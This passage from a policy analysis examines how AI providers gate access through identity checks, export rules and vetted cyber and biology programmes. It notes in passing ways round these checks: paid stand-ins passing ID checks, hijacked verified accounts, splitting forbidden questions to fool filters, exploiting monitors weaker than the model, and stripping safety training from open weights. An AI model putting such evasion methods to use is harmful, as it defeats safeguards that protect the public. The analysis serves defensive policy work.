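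Access alone does not make defenders equal to attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, whereas a hospital can't let its own agent put patient records at risk. The hospital must also test and install every fix, while an attacker needs only one weakness that the hospital hasn't fixed yet. In early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities found, but the NCSC's warning three weeks later suggests that this may be changing.

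Broad access is easiest to justify for work on a customer's own systems, where mistakes mostly affect the customer and a provider can ask for proof of ownership. It is harder to justify for agents that attack outside networks. Few charities need such an agent, and a few days is a reasonable time for a professional tester to prove they need one.

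## Identity checks

An identity check confirms who a customer is, usually with a government document and a live photograph. A letter authorising a security test is of little use to a provider that cannot tell who sent it. Banks have long used identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic now require them of some customers, and both use the contractor Persona Identities.

### What a check can establish

The customer photographs a passport or similar document. Software reads the name, date of birth and expiry date and looks for signs of tampering. The customer then takes a live selfie. The software checks that a person, not a printed photograph, is in front of the camera, and compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. The provider can also search for the name on watchlists, such as the US government's list of people under sanctions.

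The selfie is evidence that the customer is a real person, and matching it to the document shows which person. A provider that keeps a record of past checks can also find out whether that person already has an account. To stop one person from collecting free credit 500 times, a provider only needs to know that each account belongs to a different person. It needs the customer's name to comply with sanctions, for which a second account hardly matters.

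An identity check doesn't show what a customer intends to do. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice could have passed one with his own driving licence. But checks make bans last longer, because a banned customer needs another person's face and document to return, and these are harder to get than a new email address.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks

OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API in April 2025. Verification gave an organisation access to advanced models and additional features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, as IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported.

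At first, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. A reseller could therefore use the same passport to replace a banned organisation about four times a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may lead to a block. This rule is much stronger against repeat offenders, provided that OpenAI can recognise the same person when they use a different document.

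OpenAI may also check the business itself, using its legal name, address, tax number and official records. Advertisers currently need only this check. The check can show that a company exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it, but not who uses the account afterwards. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that OpenAI was verifying organisations rather than individual users.

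Ordinary ChatGPT users may also face an identity check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks for a government document to confirm that someone is eligible, and makes no exceptions. ChatGPT also predicts whether a user is under 18 and moves apparent minors to a version with extra protections. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* tells adults moved there by mistake to prove their age through Persona. The age check protects children but does nothing about fraud, since most fraudsters are adults.

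Anthropic started checking the identity of some consumer account holders in April 2026, according to *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (da Costa, 2026). Anthropic's privacy policy has covered the checks since 8 July. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that the policy applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions, and does not define the circumstances that lead to a check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* is only slightly more specific about those circumstances.

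| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When a check may occur | Before use of certain products, features, models or programmes | Before use of certain capabilities, in routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons |
| Documents accepted | Passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits, work permits | Government photo documents from most countries, such as passports, driving licences and national identity cards |
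| Documents refused | Scans, screenshots, digital licences, temporary paper documents | Scans, screenshots, digital licences, temporary paper documents |
| After a failed check | No manual override, though existing access continues | Several attempts, then a contact form |

Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks to restore access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which the US government had just blocked for foreign users. Anthropic's help page mentions "certain capabilities" without naming a model, so this is unconfirmed. Anthropic gave another reason, according to *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026). When its systems flag an account for possible fraud, a check lets the user appeal, which helps honest customers whom Anthropic might previously have banned outright.

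### From banks to data centres

Customer checks come from efforts to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what US law requires of banks. A bank must identify its customers and find out who really owns any that are companies. It must also assess the risk each customer poses, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. An AI company that only checked a customer's passport would be doing much less than a bank.

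From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

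A narrower proposal covers companies that rent out computing power. They would check only customers who use enough to train a leading AI model, with the threshold initially set at roughly the amount used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The cloud company would identify the customer's directors and anyone who controls the business or owns at least 25% of it, ask what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose.

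Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can add up a customer's computation without reading the customer's data. Verifying the purpose of that computation is harder, because training a model and running a finished one can both use a lot of computing power. A customer could also hide a project's size by dividing it among several providers. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

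In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run customer identification programmes. *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* lists fraud, theft and terrorism among the risks that such programmes address in other industries. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

The US government has since added customer checks to its chip export controls. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to ship certain chips to China, including that the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

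A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, the department had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

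The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. A data centre that already served companies for which the rule requires a licence has until mid-February 2027 to get one. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt.

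"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in US export rules. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. A customer that splits its work between unconnected providers may still escape notice, much as bank customers did by making $9,000 deposits.

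A data centre thus needs to know where a customer's ultimate parent is based and how much computing the customer uses, but it does not need to check every programmer's identity. The rule is also aimed at a different kind of customer from most people who misuse paid tiers. A fraudster with a chatbot subscription uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of 760 chips, and Egan and Heim's proposal likewise excludes the use of finished models. AI companies still largely decide for themselves whether to check subscribers.

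### Privacy

A customer can change a leaked password but not their face. Persona also works for many companies, so a single breach there could expose customers of several services.

Anthropic's handling of the data addresses part of this concern. Persona holds the documents and selfies and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example during an appeal, but does not copy them or train models on them. This reduces the damage from a break-in at Anthropic, though not from one at Persona. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who customers are, while its contract lets Persona use the data to improve Persona's fraud prevention. That purpose is reasonable, but a customer who reads only Anthropic's statement would not expect it.

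Some OpenAI customers are suspicious of the same contractor, Persona. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer said that Persona keeps face scans for up to three years and lets its business customers retrieve images of identity documents. The post shows what worried one well-informed user, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI retrieves the images.

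A more serious allegation appeared in February 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI’s KYC Partner Persona Faces Allegations of Sharing User Crypto Data* (2026) reports that three security researchers found publicly accessible Persona code that seemed to send customer data, including cryptocurrency wallet addresses, to the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Persona serves banks, which are legally required to file reports with the bureau, so it is unsurprising that its code can file them. The researchers cautioned that they had not confirmed any direct flow of data from OpenAI's checks to the government. Still, customers had no simple way to find out, and OpenAI and Persona could easily have published a clear account of where the data goes.

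Providers could avoid much of the risk where they only need to know that each account belongs to a different person. The contractor could confirm that a customer is real and has not been verified before, without giving the provider a name. With the blind signatures that Friedman and Resnick described for online communities, even the contractor could not tell which account the person then opened. This would be enough to stop people from opening many accounts to collect free credit. It would not work for sanctions checks, and the police could no longer trace an offender from the account.

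### People whose documents fail

Identity checks exclude people whose passport has expired, whose country is not on the provider's list, or who have only a digital licence. The companies probably refuse scans, screenshots and digital documents because those are easy to alter, but honest people send them too. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge described failing the check after submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document, not knowing that it would be rejected. The account then showed that verification was no longer available to the organisation. Another forum user replied that a rejected organisation can lose its chance to try again.

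*ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a complaint from an applicant who passed Persona's check and was then refused by OpenAI without a reason. OpenAI's published rules allow this, because an organisation must also meet other eligibility requirements and the company does not discuss individual decisions. The secrecy makes it harder for misusers to learn what gave them away, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting a mistake after they have handed over a passport and a face scan.

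OpenAI's best reply is that rejected customers keep their existing access. Losing the chance to try a new model is a nuisance for a hobbyist, but it could be much worse for a small company that has promised its clients a product built on that model. Allowing a second attempt with a better photograph would be a small burden on OpenAI and would hardly help forgers, who can usually open another account anyway.

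### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026, users began to report losing their Claude accounts immediately after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) gathered complaints from people who had uploaded Russian passports. One, a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, said he used Claude for work and personal projects and had been charged for his subscription two days before the suspension. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

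Anthropic's published rules depend on location and corporate ties, not citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that they bar people who are physically in unsupported countries such as Russia and China. The rules also bar companies registered in or controlled from those countries, and employees of companies registered there, even if the employees work abroad. New Zealand is a supported country, so the subscriber appears to have been eligible.

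The user who complained may have broken a rule he did not mention. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for banning someone after a check, and he could have signed up before leaving Russia. He could also be working remotely for a Russian employer. A user in Georgia published an apparent letter from Anthropic that attributed the ban to "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out that nobody has independently authenticated the letter or shown that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints.

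Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, so a passport from an unsupported country does not always lead to a ban. People who pass have little reason to post about it, so the complaints cannot show how many Russian citizens were affected. But several people in different countries reported being banned right after the upload. The passport probably played some part, perhaps by adding to signals that Anthropic already had.

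If so, it is weak evidence that someone has broken the rule Anthropic is trying to enforce. A passport shows citizenship, and many Russian citizens live outside Russia. A visa, a residence permit or a long record of connections from Auckland would be better evidence of where someone lives. Asking for one of these first would delay the decision by a few days and spare some honest customers from a ban.

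Paying for a subscription did not prevent account blocks. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions a user who said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year before losing his account. Anthropic was right not to treat his payments as proof that he was eligible, since customers in unsupported countries can pay as reliably as anyone else. But a customer who has paid for that long has a strong claim to a prompt explanation and appeal.

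### Paying someone else to pass

The checks soon created a market for people willing to take them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported in November that Russian middlemen charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly $50 to $60) to get a Claude account verified. They recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, often on building sites, and paid them a small fee to use their documents. Life.ru receives funding from the Russian government and took the story from a Telegram channel, so the price is plausible but not well established.

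A paid stand-in passes every step. The passport is genuine, the live face matches it, and a builder from Tajikistan is unlikely to be on a sanctions list. The provider learns who took the check but wrongly assumes the same person will use the account. If the buyer commits a crime with it, the records will lead to the builder, who may have earned a few dollars and understood very little of the arrangement.

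People can also get around an identity check with forged or AI-generated documents, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how often it detects such documents or how often it accepts one. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether forgery is a serious weakness or whether misusers pay stand-ins because forgery seldom works.

Even a check that people can evade makes accounts more expensive. Resellers of farmed credit can apparently afford at most about $15 per account, so a $50 verification would put many of them out of business. It would have less effect on a company that copies models on a large scale. Verifying the 24,000 accounts in the February 2026 distillation case would have cost $1.2 million to $1.4 million at $50 to $60 each. A company developing a leading model could afford that, and a bulk buyer might negotiate a lower price. Finding 24,000 people willing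 to lend their faces may be harder, especially under a rule like OpenAI's that lets each person verify only once.

The price is trivial for someone who needs a single account. Life.ru adds that buyers may still lose their accounts after paying. This hinders resellers, who must keep replacing accounts, more than a fraudster who needs one for only a month.

Thieves can avoid the check by taking over an account that has already passed it. Litan told IT Brew that criminals "just hijack the credential" and argued that companies also need to look for abnormal behaviour. A verified account may be more attractive to steal because it comes with access to advanced models.

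A provider could ask for a new selfie when an account moves to an unfamiliar device or country, or before it grants a much higher limit. A thief would fail the check, and a middleman would have to find the same builder again, perhaps months after the job ended. Honest travellers would lose a few minutes each time. The provider or its contractor would also have to keep a face template for as long as the account exists, which many customers object to. The check seems worthwhile for an account that can attack outside networks but hard to justify for one that only answers questions.

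## Vetted access to high-risk capabilities

Before granting vetted access, providers check who a customer is, why they need a risky capability and how well they protect their account. Identity alone is not enough, because an extortionist can pass an identity check as easily as a security tester can. Applicants who pass the vetting get fewer refusals or a specialised model. Everyone else gets the standard model with its usual safeguards, whether they pay nothing or $500 a month.

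### Structured access

These programmes apply what Shevlane called "structured access" in 2022. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use which capabilities, and for what. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. An early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people could use only after the company approved them.

A developer could instead publish a model and hold back some of the information needed to run it. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT because they worried about offensive replies. They left out the last piece of code the model needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. The missing code kept out people who didn't look for a substitute, whether or not they would have used the chatbot responsibly.

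OpenAI now sells its standard models to almost anyone who pays, but it still approves customers individually for some work in cybersecurity and biology.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing a product or from someone planning a break-in. Refusing it would let down the programmer, but complying could help the intruder. OpenAI decided to verify the people asking, and invited some security researchers to apply for more permissive models. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

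The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks that test a network's defences. OpenAI sets the safeguards separately for each model.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
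| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Most Blue users get standard safeguards on both Astra models. The exception is users whose organisation also has Red approval. Both models broke into AISI's hardest test network when AISI switched those safeguards off. OpenAI says it is working to reduce GPT-6 Astra's refusals for Blue users.

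Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. Individuals must be at least 18 and pass an identity check. They can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has given a few of them Red access as an exception. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret and prevents it from being copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the starting date as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later set a deadline of 1 October for existing users. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. The requirement prevents someone who steals a verified person's password from logging in without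 the device, which identity checks alone would not do.

OpenAI also requires individuals to have "an eligible paid plan" and may withdraw access if the plan no longer qualifies. It warns that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. The paid plan adds little to safety once OpenAI has checked the person's identity and login. For a volunteer who maintains free software, it is a recurring cost on top of the price of a key.

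### Switching access on and losing it

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or for a named API project before refusals decrease. OpenAI does not allow it on an organisation's default project. Users of the Codex app must also turn on a switch, which is off by default, before sending a request.

These settings limit the damage from a leaked API key. A thief who steals a key from a company's customer-service project is still subject to the standard safeguards, even if the company's security team has Red access. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must also come from an approved network address, so even a stolen key with access to the model won't work from anywhere else. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for trusted access. Companies can now keep one organisation and enable Daybreak only for internal projects.

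Individuals can lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. They must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has also removed access because of its own mistake. After fixing a technical error in its verification process, it cut off the affected Blue accounts, apologised and asked their owners to reapply under the current rules. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the error had let in anyone who should have failed verification. Removing the accounts was reasonable if OpenAI could no longer rely on the original checks. But a researcher in the middle of an investigation lost access through no fault of their own, and a temporary extension for people with a clean record would have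 been fairer.

### Anthropic's and Google's programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, which all cover the same recent models but differ in how much the safeguards allow.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised attacks, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
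| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must have a paid plan, as at OpenAI. Organisations can also apply with a funded API account or through a cloud provider. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

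Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. A company's own red team, the staff who test its systems by attacking them, must show that the company has a serious security programme. One way is to show that it has run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is weaker evidence than showing Anthropic the permission for each target, but it spares honest testers a lot of paperwork and gives Anthropic clear grounds for removing a tester who lied.

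Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for some of the security rules. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic can enforce other rules itself. It already refuses to activate Defense Access in an API workspace whose keys last longer than seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow any API keys in that tier.

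Security companies that serve clients need separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the company's staff use Claude and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. This lets a small business benefit from the restricted model without access to it, and Anthropic still knows who is writing the prompts.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is for organisations and promises early access for defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies. Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it and may not resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, which is easy for existing customers but adds a step for a hospital that uses another cloud provider.

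### Vetting for biology

OpenAI runs two programmes for biologists. The first gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models for legitimate research. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the institution's mission, and the institution must name someone to watch for insider threats. The institution must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access without a refund.

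The second programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research offers more capable models for advanced biology and has less strict monitoring. Buying a subscription does not give access to either tier. OpenAI also sponsors access for some trusted developers, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

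University labs in the United States can apply through a separate route that doesn't require an enterprise agreement. The published route for a lab in Nairobi is an institutional application under an Enterprise or Business agreement, which is a considerable obstacle for a small research group.

Anthropic's cyber programme does not relax its biology safeguards in any tier. This is sensible because skill at testing networks is not evidence that someone can be trusted with dangerous biology.

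*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological requests a model refuses, suggests keeping some content about the most dangerous agents off limits even to verified researchers. It also warns that people can share credentials or impersonate a researcher, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. A real virologist with a real university address may still want to cause harm. Restricting the few most dangerous topics for everyone avoids having to judge that person's intent, but it also hinders some work by honest virologists who study those topics.

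### Keeping a model back

A provider can also decide not to release a model to the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A provider could still release models to vetted customers during such a pause.

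In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January.

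In July, Google had already limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners because of the model's cyber abilities. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release.

Withholding a model from everyone means the provider can't misjudge which customers to trust, and no one can use a stolen account to reach it. But it also denies the model to people with harmless uses, such as a teacher who wants help with lesson plans. Withholding makes most sense while the provider's safeguards can't reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Once they can, the provider can release the model and restrict only its dangerous capabilities. Withholding also loses much of its value if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

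### Checking the request and the person together

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed a general system for restricting only a model's dangerous capabilities. The dilemma is that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A filter that reads only the conversation cannot verify either, so a misuser can invent a convincing story or split a forbidden question into several that look innocent.

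Under the proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users need to access each one. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, a moderate-risk laboratory protocol requires an identity check, and high-risk details about viruses require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model writes it and checks whether the user has the required proof. It can refuse if it is confident the answer is restricted. If it is unsure, it can write the answer but keep a more detailed record and run a further safety review before the user sees it.

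Wybitul estimates that an identity check for the moderate-risk category costs less than $2 per user, paid once, but gives no price for checking biosafety certificates. Evading the identity check would cost a misuser far more, if the $50 to $60 that Russian middlemen reportedly charge is typical. Wybitul expects identity checks mainly to deter some people and to leave a record for investigators.

Wybitul estimates the inconvenience by considering a crude system that requires users to be verified before it answers any question related to pathogens. This would affect about 0.85% of queries. If such questions were spread evenly among users, someone who asked 100 questions would have a 57% chance of facing the check at least once. In practice they are probably concentrated among biologists and medical students, so most users would never notice the check. A biologist would face it almost immediately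 but would have to pass it only once.

Wybitul argues that the system can be a strict improvement when providers apply it only to requests they would otherwise refuse. Honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. Daybreak works in much the same way. But the change may slightly reduce safety. A stolen account doesn't help a misuser if the model refuses everyone, but under access controls, a stolen verified account may get them an answer. Access controls clearly make the model more useful, but their safety depends on good account security, so OpenAI's hardware keys matter as much as its identity checks.

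The classifier is the least certain part of the plan. Wybitul suggests building a model with separate modules for sensitive subjects, so that a user could not reach its virology knowledge without activating a module that the provider can monitor. Nobody had tested that design when the proposal appeared. Ordinary filters already exist, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and a clever user may exploit the difference.

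### Sorting whole systems into three tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, classify AI systems instead of individual answers.

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously, with downloadable weights |
| AI for Exploration | Research and product development | Registered users, with stricter checks on more capable systems |
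| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records and no downloadable weights |

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the system goes in the highest of them. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would set the criteria so that developers could not choose the most convenient tier.

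The rule for autonomy is hard to apply to ordinary agents. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0 to 4, and levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its capability alone would not. Level 3 includes systems that work for extended periods with authority over external actions, which seems to cover a programming agent that updates a live website overnight. On a strict reading, a freelance web designer would have to belong to a vetted organisation to use that agent. Daybreak works better for this customer, because the designer needs approval only for work that the standard safeguards block.

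MAIAM addresses downloadable models, which Wybitul's controls cannot reach. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Testing the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions people will run, which is a good reason to consider the risks before publishing the weights.

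But the ban on publishing frontier weights works only if developers everywhere follow it. Toh and Jain propose an international body that would set standards for AI access, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Companies adopt the task force's standards voluntarily because their products need to work together, but a company that gains customers by giving its weights away has no similar reason to stop.

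### Small defenders and independent researchers

Vetting favours people whose work is easy to document. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show, among other evidence, that it has been registered as a business for at least a year and has two testers with security certificates. A skilled tester who works alone cannot meet those conditions. OpenAI also normally excludes individuals from Daybreak Red, and it does not offer Daybreak in every region.

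The harm is smaller for everyday defence because both companies let people use standard models to review their own code and fix known problems, and individuals can apply for the lower tier. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher who was blocked by Claude's safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic within three hours. The newsletter concluded that the approval depended on published work tied to a specific organisation. This is one case involving a well-known kind of applicant, so it is weak evidence of how a talented beginner would fare.

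Money can remove some of the other obstacles. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to its cyber programme, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million for work on open-source security. Credits help volunteers who already qualify, but not those whose documents don't meet the requirements. For them, a provider could accept a recommendation from an established project whose code they have helped to repair. This option would take staff time, and an impostor could earn a recommendation after months of work, so it suits the defensive tier better than the offensive ones.

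### Insiders and stolen vetted accounts

Vetted accounts are attractive to thieves. A hardware key protects the login, but malware on the researcher's computer may still copy the session token created afterwards. Tying the token to that computer would prevent a thief from using the copy elsewhere.

An insider, such as a disgruntled tester at an approved firm, does not need to steal access. The tester already has a valid key, works on a permitted device and can describe an attack as a client's test. Anthropic limits the number of people with access by capping seats, and it counts every administrator of an API organisation towards the cap. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it complies. This gives organisations a strong reason to keep the list short, but it also means that one careless invitation could interrupt the whole team's work.

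Monitoring is the main protection after approval. Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It exempts some organisations, which leaves it with less data to examine if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The requirements supplement OpenAI's other safeguards, some of which still apply even in Daybreak Red.

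### Who decides what is legitimate

Private companies make most of these decisions. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This test is so broad that a rejected applicant would struggle to know what to improve. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is more specific. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable security concerns, but they are also political judgements about other countries and their institutions.

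Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest tier in collaboration with the US government. Officials may know about threats that a company cannot see. The arrangement also means that a European firm testing its own country's power grid may depend on US officials' opinion of it. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

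Commercial interests can also affect access decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own security tools, and a security company that wants to build a competing product on their restricted models needs their permission. The restrictions serve a good purpose because an approved company could otherwise resell access to anyone. But an applicant who suspects that a provider is protecting its own product has no independent body to ask.

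Shevlane noted that developers could pass such decisions to another organisation or that governments could regulate them. Neither has happened much so far. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards against biological misuse, found no binding rules for verifying who may use AI models. As a first step, an outside reviewer could hear appeals and see the confidential evidence, so that the provider does not have to reveal its detection methods to the applicant. This would slow some decisions, but the reviewer's role could be limited to appeals against refusals and removals.

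### How much time gating buys

Vetting controls a capability only until attackers can get it elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best downloadable model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a capability that a provider restricts in January will be available without restrictions by July or August.

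The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a slightly shorter estimate of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its results how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

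Downloadable models come with few safeguards. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Downloadable models may also cost attackers less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the older closed models that performed similarly.

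With a six-month head start, a software company can use a restricted model to search its code, repair the worst flaws and send customers an update before attackers have an equally good model. Defenders can renew this head start by moving to a better restricted model while attackers catch up with the old one.

Slow approval uses up part of defenders' lead. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access would use about a twelfth of a six-month lead, but the company says reviews are currently taking longer. A two-month wait would use a third. Providers could save defenders time by approving them before a new model is ready.

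Slow updates use up more of the six months. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A defender who finds a flaw early can therefore lose the advantage by publishing the fix too long before users receive it. A browser maker can shorten that delay to days, but a hospital that must test every change to its equipment may need most of the six months, so it should be among the first to get access.

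The estimate applies only to cybersecurity, and AISI warns against using its results to judge other capabilities. However, SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. If the gap in biology is similar, vetting provides much less protection there, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than fixing software.

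## Limits that rise with good conduct

Most vetting happens before a customer gets access, when the provider has seen little of what they do. Under graduated access, every new account starts with low limits, which rise with good conduct and fall again if a warning measure, such as the rate of complaints, crosses a threshold. The thresholds are the same for a customer who spends $50,000 a month as for one who spends $50. Usage tiers that rise with spending also reward established customers, but a misuser can climb them by paying.

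### Amazon's bulk-email service

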